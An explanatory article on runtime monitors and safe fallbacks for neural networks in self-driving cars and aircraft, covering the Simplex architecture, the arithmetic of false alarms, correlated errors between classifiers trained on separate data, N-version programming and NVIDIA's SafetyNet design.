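# Neural networks that monitor other neural networks and switch to a safe fallback

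## A primary network, a monitor and a fallback

Runtime monitoring is a safety technique for machines that act on the output of a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A primary network makes the ordinary decisions. While the machine is running, a monitor checks those decisions, or the inputs behind them, and switches control to a safer fallback if the check fails. In many designs the monitor is also a neural network, trained on different data. Much of the benefit depends on the two networks making mistakes on different inputs, so that the monitor can catch the primary network's errors, and designers hope that the different training will achieve this.

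In a self-driving car, one network takes images from the front camera and outputs a steering angle and a speed. Suppose the car is driving through a town and a lorry is lying on its side across the road, a scene that was very rare in the network's training images. The network outputs a command to continue at 50 km/h. A second network receives the same image and scores how likely this output is to be wrong, from 0 to 1. The score is 0.93, which is above the limit of 0.8, so the car's software discards the command and applies the brakes.

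The primary network, here the one that steers, makes the decisions that the machine normally carries out. The monitor, here the network that computes the score, judges whether the primary network is reliable on the current input or decision. The switching rule uses the monitor's output to choose between the primary network and the fallback, usually with a threshold such as the 0.8 in the car. The fallback, here braking, is the safer action, controller or model that takes over after an alarm.

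A fallback does not have to match the primary network's abilities. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking, a safe hover and driving at restricted speed as examples, all cruder than normal operation and easier to analyse. Crude fallbacks can also be dangerous. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway, and that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

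The switching rule must also specify when the primary regains control. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable. They mention hysteresis as one remedy. In the car, this would mean braking at a score of 0.8 but returning control only once the score has dropped below, say, 0.5. Some systems use a milder intervention called shielding, which blocks or alters a single action and leaves the primary in charge.

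### Why an identical copy is not enough

Engineers have long protected computers by running several copies of them. In triple modular redundancy, three copies do the same calculation and the majority result is used, so if a stray particle flips a bit in one copy's memory, the other two outvote it. Neural networks need this protection as much as other software does. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues note in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper on aviation, that the chips that run large networks have a lot of buffer memory and are often vulnerable to such errors.

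Running several copies of a network does not protect against a mistake that the network learned. As Forsberg and colleagues observe, a network that no longer trains during operation always gives the same output for the same input. If the car's network outputs the wrong command for an overturned lorry, three copies of it will output the same wrong command, so a vote among them will not catch the error.

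Redundant components that are identical can all fail from the same software fault, a problem that predates neural networks. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work on mission-critical systems, cites operating experience from nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern about common causes of failure. The established defence is design diversity, which means deliberately building differences into redundant components. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about learned components in *Synergistic Simplex* and recommend using different algorithms or different sensors instead of identical copies.

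With neural networks, designers can also vary the training data, which largely determine what a network does and are always incomplete. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with 2^24 possible colours. There are 2 to the power of about 6.3 million such pictures, so any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them. Two networks trained on different samples have at least partly different gaps.

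How much a second network helps depends on how often both networks are wrong on the same input. Suppose each network is wrong on one picture in 1,000. Both would be wrong on one picture in a million if their errors were independent, but on one in 1,000 if their errors always coincided, in which case the second network would add nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes, and researchers have measured how often image classifiers make errors on the same pictures.

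### Four meanings of "different data"

"Different data" can mean at least four things, and the case for expecting different mistakes is not equally good in all of them.

In the plainest sense, networks have different training data when they learn the same task from separate samples. For example, two teams might photograph different cities and each train a network to find pedestrians. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, proposes a controller of this type, with several neural networks that take the same inputs and produce the same kind of output but may differ in their internal design, their training data or both. A protected part of the computer combines their outputs by voting, and a monitor there decides whether the result goes to the motors or a simple safe controller takes over. Separate datasets can still share gaps,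 because some hazards, such as overturned lorries, are rare in every city.

A monitor can instead learn from examples of dangerous behaviour. Unlike the primary network, it then learns to recognise a decision that is going wrong without learning to make the right one. Ferreira and colleagues describe work by Kuhn and colleagues, who trained a model to predict disengagements, the moments when a self-driving car gives up control, using the camera images and vehicle data leading up to past ones. Biondi and colleagues suggest that detecting a faulty command may be far simpler than computing a correct one. If so, the monitor could be a network small enough for engineers to verify or to test almost exhaustively. But somebody has to collect examples of failures first, and these won't include any kind of failure that has never occurred.

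A monitor can also use a different sensor from the primary network. Ferreira and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to check a network that labels each part of a camera picture. If the network labels a patch as flat road but the laser points there form a wall, something is wrong. Glare that blinds a camera may not affect lidar. The method works best for geometrical questions. Lidar can confirm that an object is there, but according to the survey, simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor a purely semantic task such as classification.

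The monitor may also be trained on a much broader corpus than the primary. The car's network learned from driving pictures, whereas a general model that learned from varied images and text probably had overturned lorries among its examples, along with floods, parades and escaped cattle. Zheng and colleagues describe how such models can infer the attributes, interactions and intentions of the things in a scene, as well as name them. A broader corpus does not guarantee that the monitor is independent of the primary, because both corpora may contain the same sort of material, with the same omissions and labelling habits.

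A related family of monitors tests only whether the input is familiar, without working out the right decision. An input unlike those the network was trained on is called out-of-distribution. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds. An object may belong to no category in the training labels, such as a dog on the road when the labels did not include dogs. Fog or a failing camera may alter the picture of an ordinary scene. A known object may also look unusual, like pedestrians in winter coats when all the training pictures were taken in summer. Some of these monitors learn from the primary network's own training data. One example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on familiar pictures, a poor reconstruction suggests that the picture is unfamiliar.

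In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues stress that many out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, do no harm, and that networks also fail on familiar inputs. The best accuracy they cite on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is close to 91%, so the network gets about one picture in eleven wrong even though the test and training pictures come from the same source. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, most monitors based on out-of-distribution detection produced many false positives and many false negatives when scored on catching the network's actual errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore favour judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches.

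### The Simplex architecture

The idea of using a simple, reliable component to supervise a more capable but less trusted one predates neural monitors. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this pattern, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for which Sha chaired the committee, summarises it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

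In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that BubbleSort, a slow and simple method, always sorts a list correctly, but cannot prove the same of a fast and complicated program. They run the fast program first, with a verified guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A timer limits its running time. When it finishes, the guard goes through the list once to check the order. If the result is late or wrong, BubbleSort sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

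Sorting is a convenient case because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In flight control it may be impossible to determine whether a command is correct. Sha's rule for such systems tests only whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others, whether or not they are correct. Nesti and colleagues require the machine to stay among the states from which the safe controller can still bring it back to equilibrium. They used a mathematical estimate of this region for a swinging pendulum. A small rover was harder to describe in equations, so for that they used limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles.

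Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which protects its computing hardware with triple-triple redundancy. For software, it has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can handle.

In the classical pattern, engineers have verified the monitor and the fallback but not the primary network. The drawback is that such systems are cautious. Bansal and colleagues describe a version for cars in which a conventional lidar algorithm looks for obstacles that the neural network missed. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to derive a maximum safe speed. But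 the system can override the network only by bringing the car to a full stop, and it can lose a good deal of performance even when the network is working properly.

A neural monitor comes without a formal guarantee. Zheng and colleagues observe that a threshold estimated from tests is only evidence. The reason to use one anyway is that many dangers are hard to write down as a rule. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle. Neither a laser nor a simple rule about raw pixel values can tell the two apart. Engineers still disagree over whether a safety monitor should be a learned component.

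### What a monitor saves and what it costs

A monitor can miss a dangerous error by the primary network, or raise a false alarm when the primary's decision was safe. Which errors are dangerous depends on the situation and can change within minutes. Forsberg and colleagues give the example of an aircraft landing by camera, where the critical mistake during the approach is to take a motorway for a runway, but near the ground it is to overlook an obstacle on the tarmac.

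Four numbers are enough for a rough account. Let *p* be the share of the primary's decisions that are dangerous errors, *s* the share of those errors that the monitor catches, *a* the share of safe decisions on which it raises a false alarm, and *f* the probability that the fallback itself does harm when it takes over. The expected harm per decision is then

*p*(1 − *s*) + [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*]*f*

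The first term is the rate of dangerous errors that the monitor misses. The expression in square brackets is the rate of all alarms, true and false. Each alarm switches control to a fallback that fails with probability *f*. The formula assumes that every missed dangerous error does harm and that the fallback is equally likely to fail after a true alarm and after a false one.

Suppose the car makes 1,000,000 decisions, with *p* = 0.001, *s* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.01. The primary network makes 1,000 dangerous errors, of which the monitor catches 900 and misses 100. The monitor also raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,000 safe decisions, which adds 9,990 alarms. Alarm precision, the share of all alarms that are raised on dangerous errors, is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8.3%. Safe decisions outnumber dangerous errors 999 to 1, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces about eleven false alarms for every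 true one.

| Fallback failure rate *f* | Harm from misses | Harm after true alarms | Harm after false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2% | 100 | 18 | 200 | 318 |
| 8.3% | 100 | 74 | 826 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,189 |

Without a monitor the car would do harm 1,000 times. A fallback that fails 2% of the time reduces this to about 318. One that fails 10% of the time raises it to about 1,189, so that the car would be safer with no monitor at all. The two cases meet at 8.3%, and this is no accident. The harm without a monitor is *p*, and setting the formula to be less than *p* gives

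*f* < *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

The right-hand side is alarm precision, the chance that the primary's decision is dangerous when an alarm sounds. Switching to the fallback helps only if *f*, the chance that the fallback does harm when an alarm sounds, is lower than alarm precision.

A better primary network can therefore make a monitor harmful. If the error rate drops tenfold, to *p* = 0.0001, and nothing else changes, the monitor catches 90 errors and raises 9,999 false alarms, so alarm precision falls to 0.9%. With the fallback that fails 2% of the time, total harm is about 212, compared with 100 without a monitor.

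A more sensitive threshold can increase total harm for the same reason. In the original car, with *f* = 2%, a lower threshold might raise *s* from 0.9 to 0.95 but also raise *a* from 0.01 to 0.03. Misses would halve to 50, but alarms would nearly triple to 30,920, and total harm would rise from 318 to about 668.

A high score on some common benchmarks does not establish that a monitor would make a machine safer. Ferreira and colleagues list, among the usual measures, the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when its threshold lets 95% of good inputs through, which means *a* = 0.05. At the car's error rate of one in 1,000, a monitor with that threshold would have an alarm precision of just under 2%, even if it caught every dangerous error.

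Both assumptions behind the formula can be wrong. Many dangerous errors cause no accident, and if only half of them did harm, the limit on *f* would also halve, to about 4.1%. The fallback may also do worse after true alarms than after false ones, because the fog that misled the primary can impair the fallback too. Suppose the car's fallback fails 50% of the time after a true alarm and 2% of the time after a false one. Total harm is then about 750, which is still better than having no monitor. False alarms are so numerous here that the fallback's safety in ordinary situations matters more than its performance in emergencies.

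The formula leaves out lost service. Even a fallback that never fails would interrupt the car unnecessarily 9,990 times, and passengers would not tolerate that for long. Ferreira and colleagues describe a proposal by Guérin and colleagues to report three quantities for any monitored system: the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost.

Training data affect the calculation mainly through *s*, which measures the monitor only on the inputs where the primary is dangerously wrong. The monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to *s*. Suppose the monitor is a second driving network, both networks are right on 99.9% of inputs, and the alarm sounds whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, the second network is right on about 99.9% of the inputs that the first gets wrong, and *s* is at least 0.999. But *s* is zero if the two always give the same wrong answer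 on the same inputs, because they never disagree.

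## Image classifiers trained on separate data that make the same mistakes

Researchers usually measure how far two networks share their mistakes using the error correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the events "network 1 is wrong" and "network 2 is wrong". It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, are convenient for measuring it because every test picture has a label that researchers can check both networks against.

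### From correlation to joint failures

Suppose each network is wrong with probability *p*. Score a network 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both networks are wrong, minus *p*², which is what that probability would be if the errors were independent. Each score has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The Pearson correlation, written *ρ*, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

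*ρ* = [P(both wrong) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Solving for the joint failure rate gives

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each network has an error rate of *p* = 0.001 and their errors have a correlation of *ρ* = 0.6, both are wrong on about 600 inputs in a million, instead of the one in a million expected if their errors were independent. Correlation accounts for most joint failures when *ρ* is much larger than *p*, so even a correlation of 0.01 produces about 11 joint failures per million inputs.

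The share of one network's errors that the other also makes is the joint failure rate divided by *p*, which equals *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*). When errors are rare, this share is almost exactly *ρ*, so an error correlation of 0.6 means the second network is also wrong on about 60% of the inputs that the first gets wrong.

### Splitting the training data

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured the correlation between classifiers' mistakes, because redundancy could shorten the testing of self-driving cars only if that correlation were very low. They used the 26 letters from EMNIST, a standard set of handwritten characters, and CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories. The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture.

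Gottschalk and colleagues trained the networks in pairs and varied three things. The two networks learned either from the same pictures or from two halves with no picture in common. They had the same architecture, or one had an extra layer of filters. They used either the same initialiser, the rule for drawing a network's random starting values, or two different ones. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

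| What differed between the two networks | EMNIST correlation | EMNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 correlation | CIFAR10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Initialiser | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.74 | 72.2% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and initialiser | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| Data and initialiser | 0.58 | 89.8% | 0.65 | 66.1% |
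| Data and architecture | 0.57 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.3% |
| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Training on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 on letters and from about 0.73 to 0.65 on photographs, while changing the architecture or the initialiser did not change it. A statistical test still rejected independence for every combination, and even the most diverse letter networks shared about 62% of their errors.

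The accuracy columns make the gain look even smaller. Networks trained on separate data made less correlated errors, but they were also less accurate, so the pairs were wrong together at least as often. For letters, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 6.5% both when nothing differed between the networks and when everything did. For photographs, the rate rises from about 22% to 26%. The drop in accuracy is puzzling, because Gottschalk and colleagues report that they trained every network on half of the data, whether or not its partner had the same half.

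Doran and Reif (2020) got a similar result in a smaller experiment, described in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*. They split the 60,000 training pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, trained an identical network on each half and added the two networks' outputs. Individually, the networks classified 99.42% and 99.56% of the test digits correctly. Together they reached 99.57%, while one network trained on all 60,000 pictures reached 99.58%. With two other versions of the network, the pair also scored slightly below the single network. Splitting a fixed set of training pictures makes each network less accurate, and in these experiments combining the two networks recovered about as much accuracy as the split had lost.

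Both experiments split an existing collection, so the two halves came from the same source and probably had much the same gaps. Pictures collected by two teams in different countries would differ more, and each team could train its classifier on all of its pictures. Neither experiment tested how much lower the correlation between the classifiers' mistakes would then be.

### Why the mistakes coincide

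Networks trained on separate data can make the same mistakes because some pictures are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of pictures are hard, that each network gets a random half of these wrong, and that neither is ever wrong on the rest. Each network then has an error rate of 0.5%. If their errors were independent across all pictures, both would be wrong on 25 pictures in a million. Instead, both are wrong on a quarter of the hard pictures, or 2,500 in a million, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.5. Their errors are correlated overall even though they are independent within the hard pictures. Eckhardt and Lee made an argument of this kind about ordinary software in 1985. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), they showed that engineers cannot assume as a matter of principle that separately written programs are independent.

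If difficulty alone explained the correlation, it should disappear among pictures of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this using softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers, and so how unsure it is. They added the two networks' entropies for each picture and sorted the pictures by this sum into eight groups of equal size. For the most diverse pairs, the correlation fell to 0.27 on letters and 0.23 on photographs in the group where the networks were least sure, but was 1.0 and 0.99 in the group where they were most sure.

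When these networks were confidently wrong, they were almost always wrong together. Shared errors are most harmful in these cases, because disagreement between the networks would be the only warning. One possible cause is pictures with wrong or debatable labels, where sensible answers are counted as errors. If that explains many of the confident errors, the true correlation is lower than the measured one. Otherwise, the networks have learned the same misleading pattern from different pictures.

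The overlap also matters for security, because inputs that an attacker crafts to mislead one network often mislead another network trained on separate data.

### Training networks to differ

Gottschalk and colleagues next trained two networks together and tried to make their mistakes differ. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, an added term in the training objective penalised the other for assigning probability to that same answer. A weight, *λ*, set the strength of the penalty.

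A mild penalty helped, but stronger ones did harm. With *λ* = 0, at least one of the two networks was right on about 93.5% of letters, which agrees with the joint failure rate of 6.5% from the formula. With *λ* around 7.5, the correlation fell to about 0.5 and the share of letters that at least one network got right rose by almost one percentage point, though average accuracy fell slightly. At *λ* = 200, the correlation was below 0.3, but average accuracy had dropped from over 91% to about 72%.

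The side effects were clearer with five networks. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained them separately, at least one of the five was right on 96% of letters. A moderate penalty raised this to 97%, and a strong one lowered it to 93%. Under the strong penalty, one network kept its 91% accuracy while the other four fell to between 39% and 73%, and the average correlation was still 0.43. A network can reduce such a penalty by giving different but worse answers. Another penalty, which targeted the correlation directly, pushed it below zero, but the five networks gained less from it than from the first penalty.

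Giving the networks different views of the same object worked much better. Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into three-dimensional clouds of points. They rotated each digit through five fixed angles, flattened the results into pictures and trained one network per angle. The average error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five letter networks given the same picture. Individually, these networks were poor, with accuracies between 70% and 82%. Adding up their outputs raised accuracy to 89%, while the letter networks improved only from 91% to 92%. Penalizing shared errors brought no further improvement.

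At an accuracy of about 75% and a correlation of 0.24, one network is still wrong on about 43% of the pictures that another gets wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues also caution that their viewing angles are toy sensors, and that the result does not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The result still suggests that a designer with a limited budget should spend it on a second viewpoint rather than a second set of the same kind of pictures.

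### Using disagreement as an alarm

The joint failure rate, which measures how often both networks misclassify the same image, overstates how often a monitor misses an error, because two wrong networks can still disagree. If one classifies a 7 as a 1 and the other classifies it as a 9, a monitor that raises an alarm when they disagree catches the error.

Using disagreement as the alarm also limits the share of false alarms. If the two networks are equally accurate, the first is wrong alone exactly as often as the second is, so at least half of all alarms are real, however correlated the errors are. Suppose the car with 1,000,000 decisions and 1,000 dangerous errors gets a second driving network that is just as accurate, with *ρ* = 0.6. Both networks are wrong about 600 times. The alarm catches the other 400 errors and goes off falsely another 400 times. With a fallback that does harm on 2%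 of alarms, total harm is about 616 if every joint error is the same error, and less if some are not. It would be 1,000 without a monitor and about 40 if the networks' errors were independent.

Doran and Reif tried this on digits, with a system that outputs a digit if two networks agree and "Undecided" if they do not. They compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, an older design in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. All the networks learned from the same 60,000 pictures, so the experiment varied the design but not the data. Doran and Reif published percentages for 10,000 test digits, which can be used to work out how well each network would monitor another. In the table below, "Similar" means that two networks differed only in the number of bits used for their internal signals.

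| Primary network | Monitor | Primary's errors | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Similar convolutional | 42 | 21 | 21 | 25 |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 42 | 23 | 19 | 135 |
| Fully connected | Similar fully connected | 160 | 48 | 112 | 25 |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 160 | 141 | 19 | 17 |

For the convolutional network, the better primary, a monitor of a different design was hardly better than a near twin. It caught two more errors but raised more than five times as many false alarms, because it was itself wrong more often. The last row shows an excellent result, but its monitor is the more accurate network, which a designer would normally use as the primary. When both networks were wrong, they usually gave the same answer. The two convolutional networks gave different answers on three of the 24 digits they both got wrong, and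 across the pairs in the table, the networks disagreed on between about a tenth and a quarter of their joint errors. These counts are small, but a designer should not expect disagreement to reveal many joint errors when there are only ten possible answers.

The response to a disagreement depends on the machine. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that ran pairs of ordinary programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew flew on with backup procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals, and any difference turned the signals red. Both systems had a tolerable fallback,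 but where there is none, engineers add a third version and take a vote.

### N-version machine learning

In 2019, Fumio Machida, a computer scientist at the University of Tsukuba, proposed applying this method to neural networks under the name N-version machine learning. The system runs several models, or one model on several versions of the input, and combines the results. In 2022, Takahashi, Machida and Wen studied how diversified data affect image classifiers with three versions. In 2024, Wen, Machida and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving cars.

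Machida's early work introduced two measures. Coverage of errors is the share of inputs that at least one version gets right, so with two classifiers it is 1 minus the joint failure rate. Certainty is the share that all versions get right. The share of inputs that any system selecting among its versions' answers gets right lies between these two values. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, adapted both measures to object detectors, networks that draw a labelled box around each car or pedestrian in a picture. They count individual objects instead of whole pictures, because a detector that finds nine cars out of ten has only partly failed.

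Nagao and Machida tested the measures in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 2,000 pictures from each of five cameras on a simulated car. One system fed the pictures from all five cameras to the same detector. The other fed the central camera's pictures to five detectors of different designs.

| System | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| One detector, five cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 |
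| Five detectors, one camera | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Five detectors covered more errors than five cameras, which seems to contradict Gottschalk and colleagues on both counts. The likely reason is that the amount of difference between versions seems to matter more than the kind. The cameras sat only 30 centimetres apart and saw nearly the same scene, while the digits had been rotated through much larger angles. The detectors came from different design families and so differed more than the letter networks, which varied by a single layer.

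Nagao and Machida also give failure rates for whole pictures, where a detector fails if it makes any mistake in the picture. The first detector failed on 31.1% of pictures, and both detectors failed on 29.0%. These figures and the certainty give an error correlation of about 0.74 between the two detectors. The correlation is about 0.87 when the same detector is used with two neighbouring cameras.

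At least one detector was right about almost every object, but counting votes was a poor way to find out which one. When detectors disagree about an object, the affirmative rule keeps any box that at least one detector drew, the consensus rule keeps a box if half or more drew it, and the unanimous rule keeps a box only if all of them drew it. Nagao and Machida scored the results by mean average precision, a standard measure for detectors that runs from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588. Five detectors together scored 0.563 under the affirmative rule, 0.559 under consensus and 0.410 under unanimity, all worse than the best detector alone. Leaving out the weakest and using consensus gave 0.609.

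The rules carry different safety risks even when their scores are close. The affirmative rule is the least likely to miss a pedestrian and the most likely to brake for something that isn't there, and the unanimity rule is the reverse. These results come from one simulated town, and Nagao and Machida varied the cameras and designs but did not separate the training data.

### The precedent in ordinary software

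N-version machine learning takes its name from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the machine acts on the majority result. N-version programming relies on the teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the best-known test of that assumption in a 1986 paper.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

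Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot have been the reason.

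Some of the faults were mistakes that anyone might make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong on a computer with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several programmers considered only one of the two possible angles at the chosen point, 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others, much as some pictures are harder for any network.

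Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was too small, the testing too light and the programming too casual. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' published experiments, where such figures existed, and that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. Meanwhile, a group led by NASA had tested this with 20 other programs and also found dependent failures.

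A better defence of N-version programming is that versions whose failures are correlated can still be worth having. The reply's figures support this. A single program failed on 0.0007 of cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.00004, about one-eighteenth as often. The survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes another project, PODS, in which three versions of a protection controller combined by a vote were more reliable than the best single version.

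Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI coding agents and again found that programs failed together more often than expected, but that voting still reduced failures. Their 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with an expected 115. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs with a vote. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Voting removed errors made by only one program, but nearly every trio that failed at all still failed on about 419 cases, most of them traceable to the same geometrical mistake.

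How far this defence applies to neural networks depends on how much they share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure called redundancy effectiveness, which is the improvement from voting divided by the improvement expected if failures were independent. By a rough calculation, it was about 94% for Knight and Leveson's trios. For Gottschalk and colleagues' five letter-recognition networks, a majority vote was right on about 92% of pictures, compared with 91% for a single network and over 99% expected under independence, so redundancy effectiveness was roughly 10%.

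The gap is so large because the students' programs failed far more independently than these classifiers, even though the experiment on them discredited the assumption of independence in software. On average, a single program failed on 700 cases in a million, and two programs failed together on at most 40, about 6% as many. Networks trained on separate letters shared 62% of their failures.

### Proving that two networks are independent

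Another pair of networks might do better than the ones in these experiments, but showing that its failures are nearly independent takes a lot of labelled pictures. For joint failures to be as rare as they would be if the networks failed independently, *ρ* must be about as small as *p*. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that establishing this with 95% confidence takes nearly 4 million labelled pictures when *p* = 0.001, assuming that the true correlation is exactly zero. Testing the pair directly, without assuming anything about correlation, would take about 3 million pictures with no joint failures.

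The amount of testing needed grows with 1/*p*², so it rises as the networks improve. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper on conventional software, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. They also conclude that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. Knight and Leveson put the requirement for critical systems on airliners at no more than one failure in a billion hours of operation.

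## NVIDIA's design for a network that learns how not to drive

Networks that learn the same task tend to share mistakes, even when their training pictures differ. A monitor could avoid this by learning a different task. The chip maker NVIDIA applied for an American patent on a self-driving system of this type on 25 January 2019 and received it on 19 October 2021. In *Detection of hazardous driving using machine learning*, Shirvani, Bramley and colleagues (2021) describe a primary network, PlanningNet, that learns how to drive, and a monitor, SafetyNet, that learns only how not to drive. They compare SafetyNet to a passenger who doesn't know the route but can judge whether the driver's next move is dangerous. A third component, the arbiter, which consists of the simplest and most dependable hardware and software in the car, decides whether to override PlanningNet.

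### One decision, step by step

Suppose the car comes up behind a slow van. PlanningNet processes the sensor data and outputs two plans in order of preference. The first is to move into the left lane and overtake, and the second is to slow down and follow the van. PlanningNet also sends an intention signal, which marks the lane change as deliberate.

SafetyNet receives both plans and the steering, throttle and brake commands that would carry them out. Its other inputs include the positions and speeds of detected objects, a map of the occupied space around the car, the weather and the driving mode, such as comfort or sport. It outputs a hazard level between 0 and 1 for each plan. If a motorcycle is approaching fast in the left lane, overtaking might score 0.85 and following the van 0.10.

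The arbiter then weighs PlanningNet's order of preference against the hazard levels, and in this case the car stays behind the van. Engineers use tests and rules of thumb to set the hazard level at which the arbiter starts comparing plans, and how large a difference has to be before it counts.

Shirvani and colleagues also describe two other responses to an alarm. In the first, PlanningNet has about 100 milliseconds, or three camera frames, to produce a new plan while the arbiter keeps the controls unchanged. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres in that time. If the new plan is late or raises another alarm, the arbiter switches to a backup system or to the human driver. In the second, SafetyNet itself corrects the steering or braking for a second or two, and then the arbiter decides whether PlanningNet can resume.

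The intention signal is meant to prevent false alarms. A planned lane change and a car drifting out of its lane can both begin with the same movement to the left, and without the signal SafetyNet could confuse them. In an emergency, a false alarm could cause a crash. Shirvani and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that the car can avoid only by swerving. If SafetyNet has learned that hard cornering is dangerous, it could block the swerve. The intention signal makes SafetyNet apply a more lenient standard or, in one version, turns off its alarms.

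The drawback is that the primary network can now turn off its own monitor's alarms. A fault in PlanningNet might send the car the wrong way and also mark the movement as intended. To test whether SafetyNet is working, Shirvani and colleagues suggest that it could look for the threat that PlanningNet is reacting to. The same comparison could reveal that PlanningNet is reacting to a threat that doesn't exist, but not in the version that turns off every alarm.

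### Learning from reckless driving

SafetyNet first trains alongside a hand-written safety check in a range of scenarios. It then trains by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, in a simulator full of cars doing unsafe things. A network called RecklessdriverNet can simulate a misbehaving PlanningNet. Engineers can add recordings of real accidents and moments when a human driver had to take over. Shirvani and colleagues are wary of training PlanningNet on the same artificial hazards because it already has many tasks to learn and might overfit, which means doing well in situations that resemble its training examples and badly in others.

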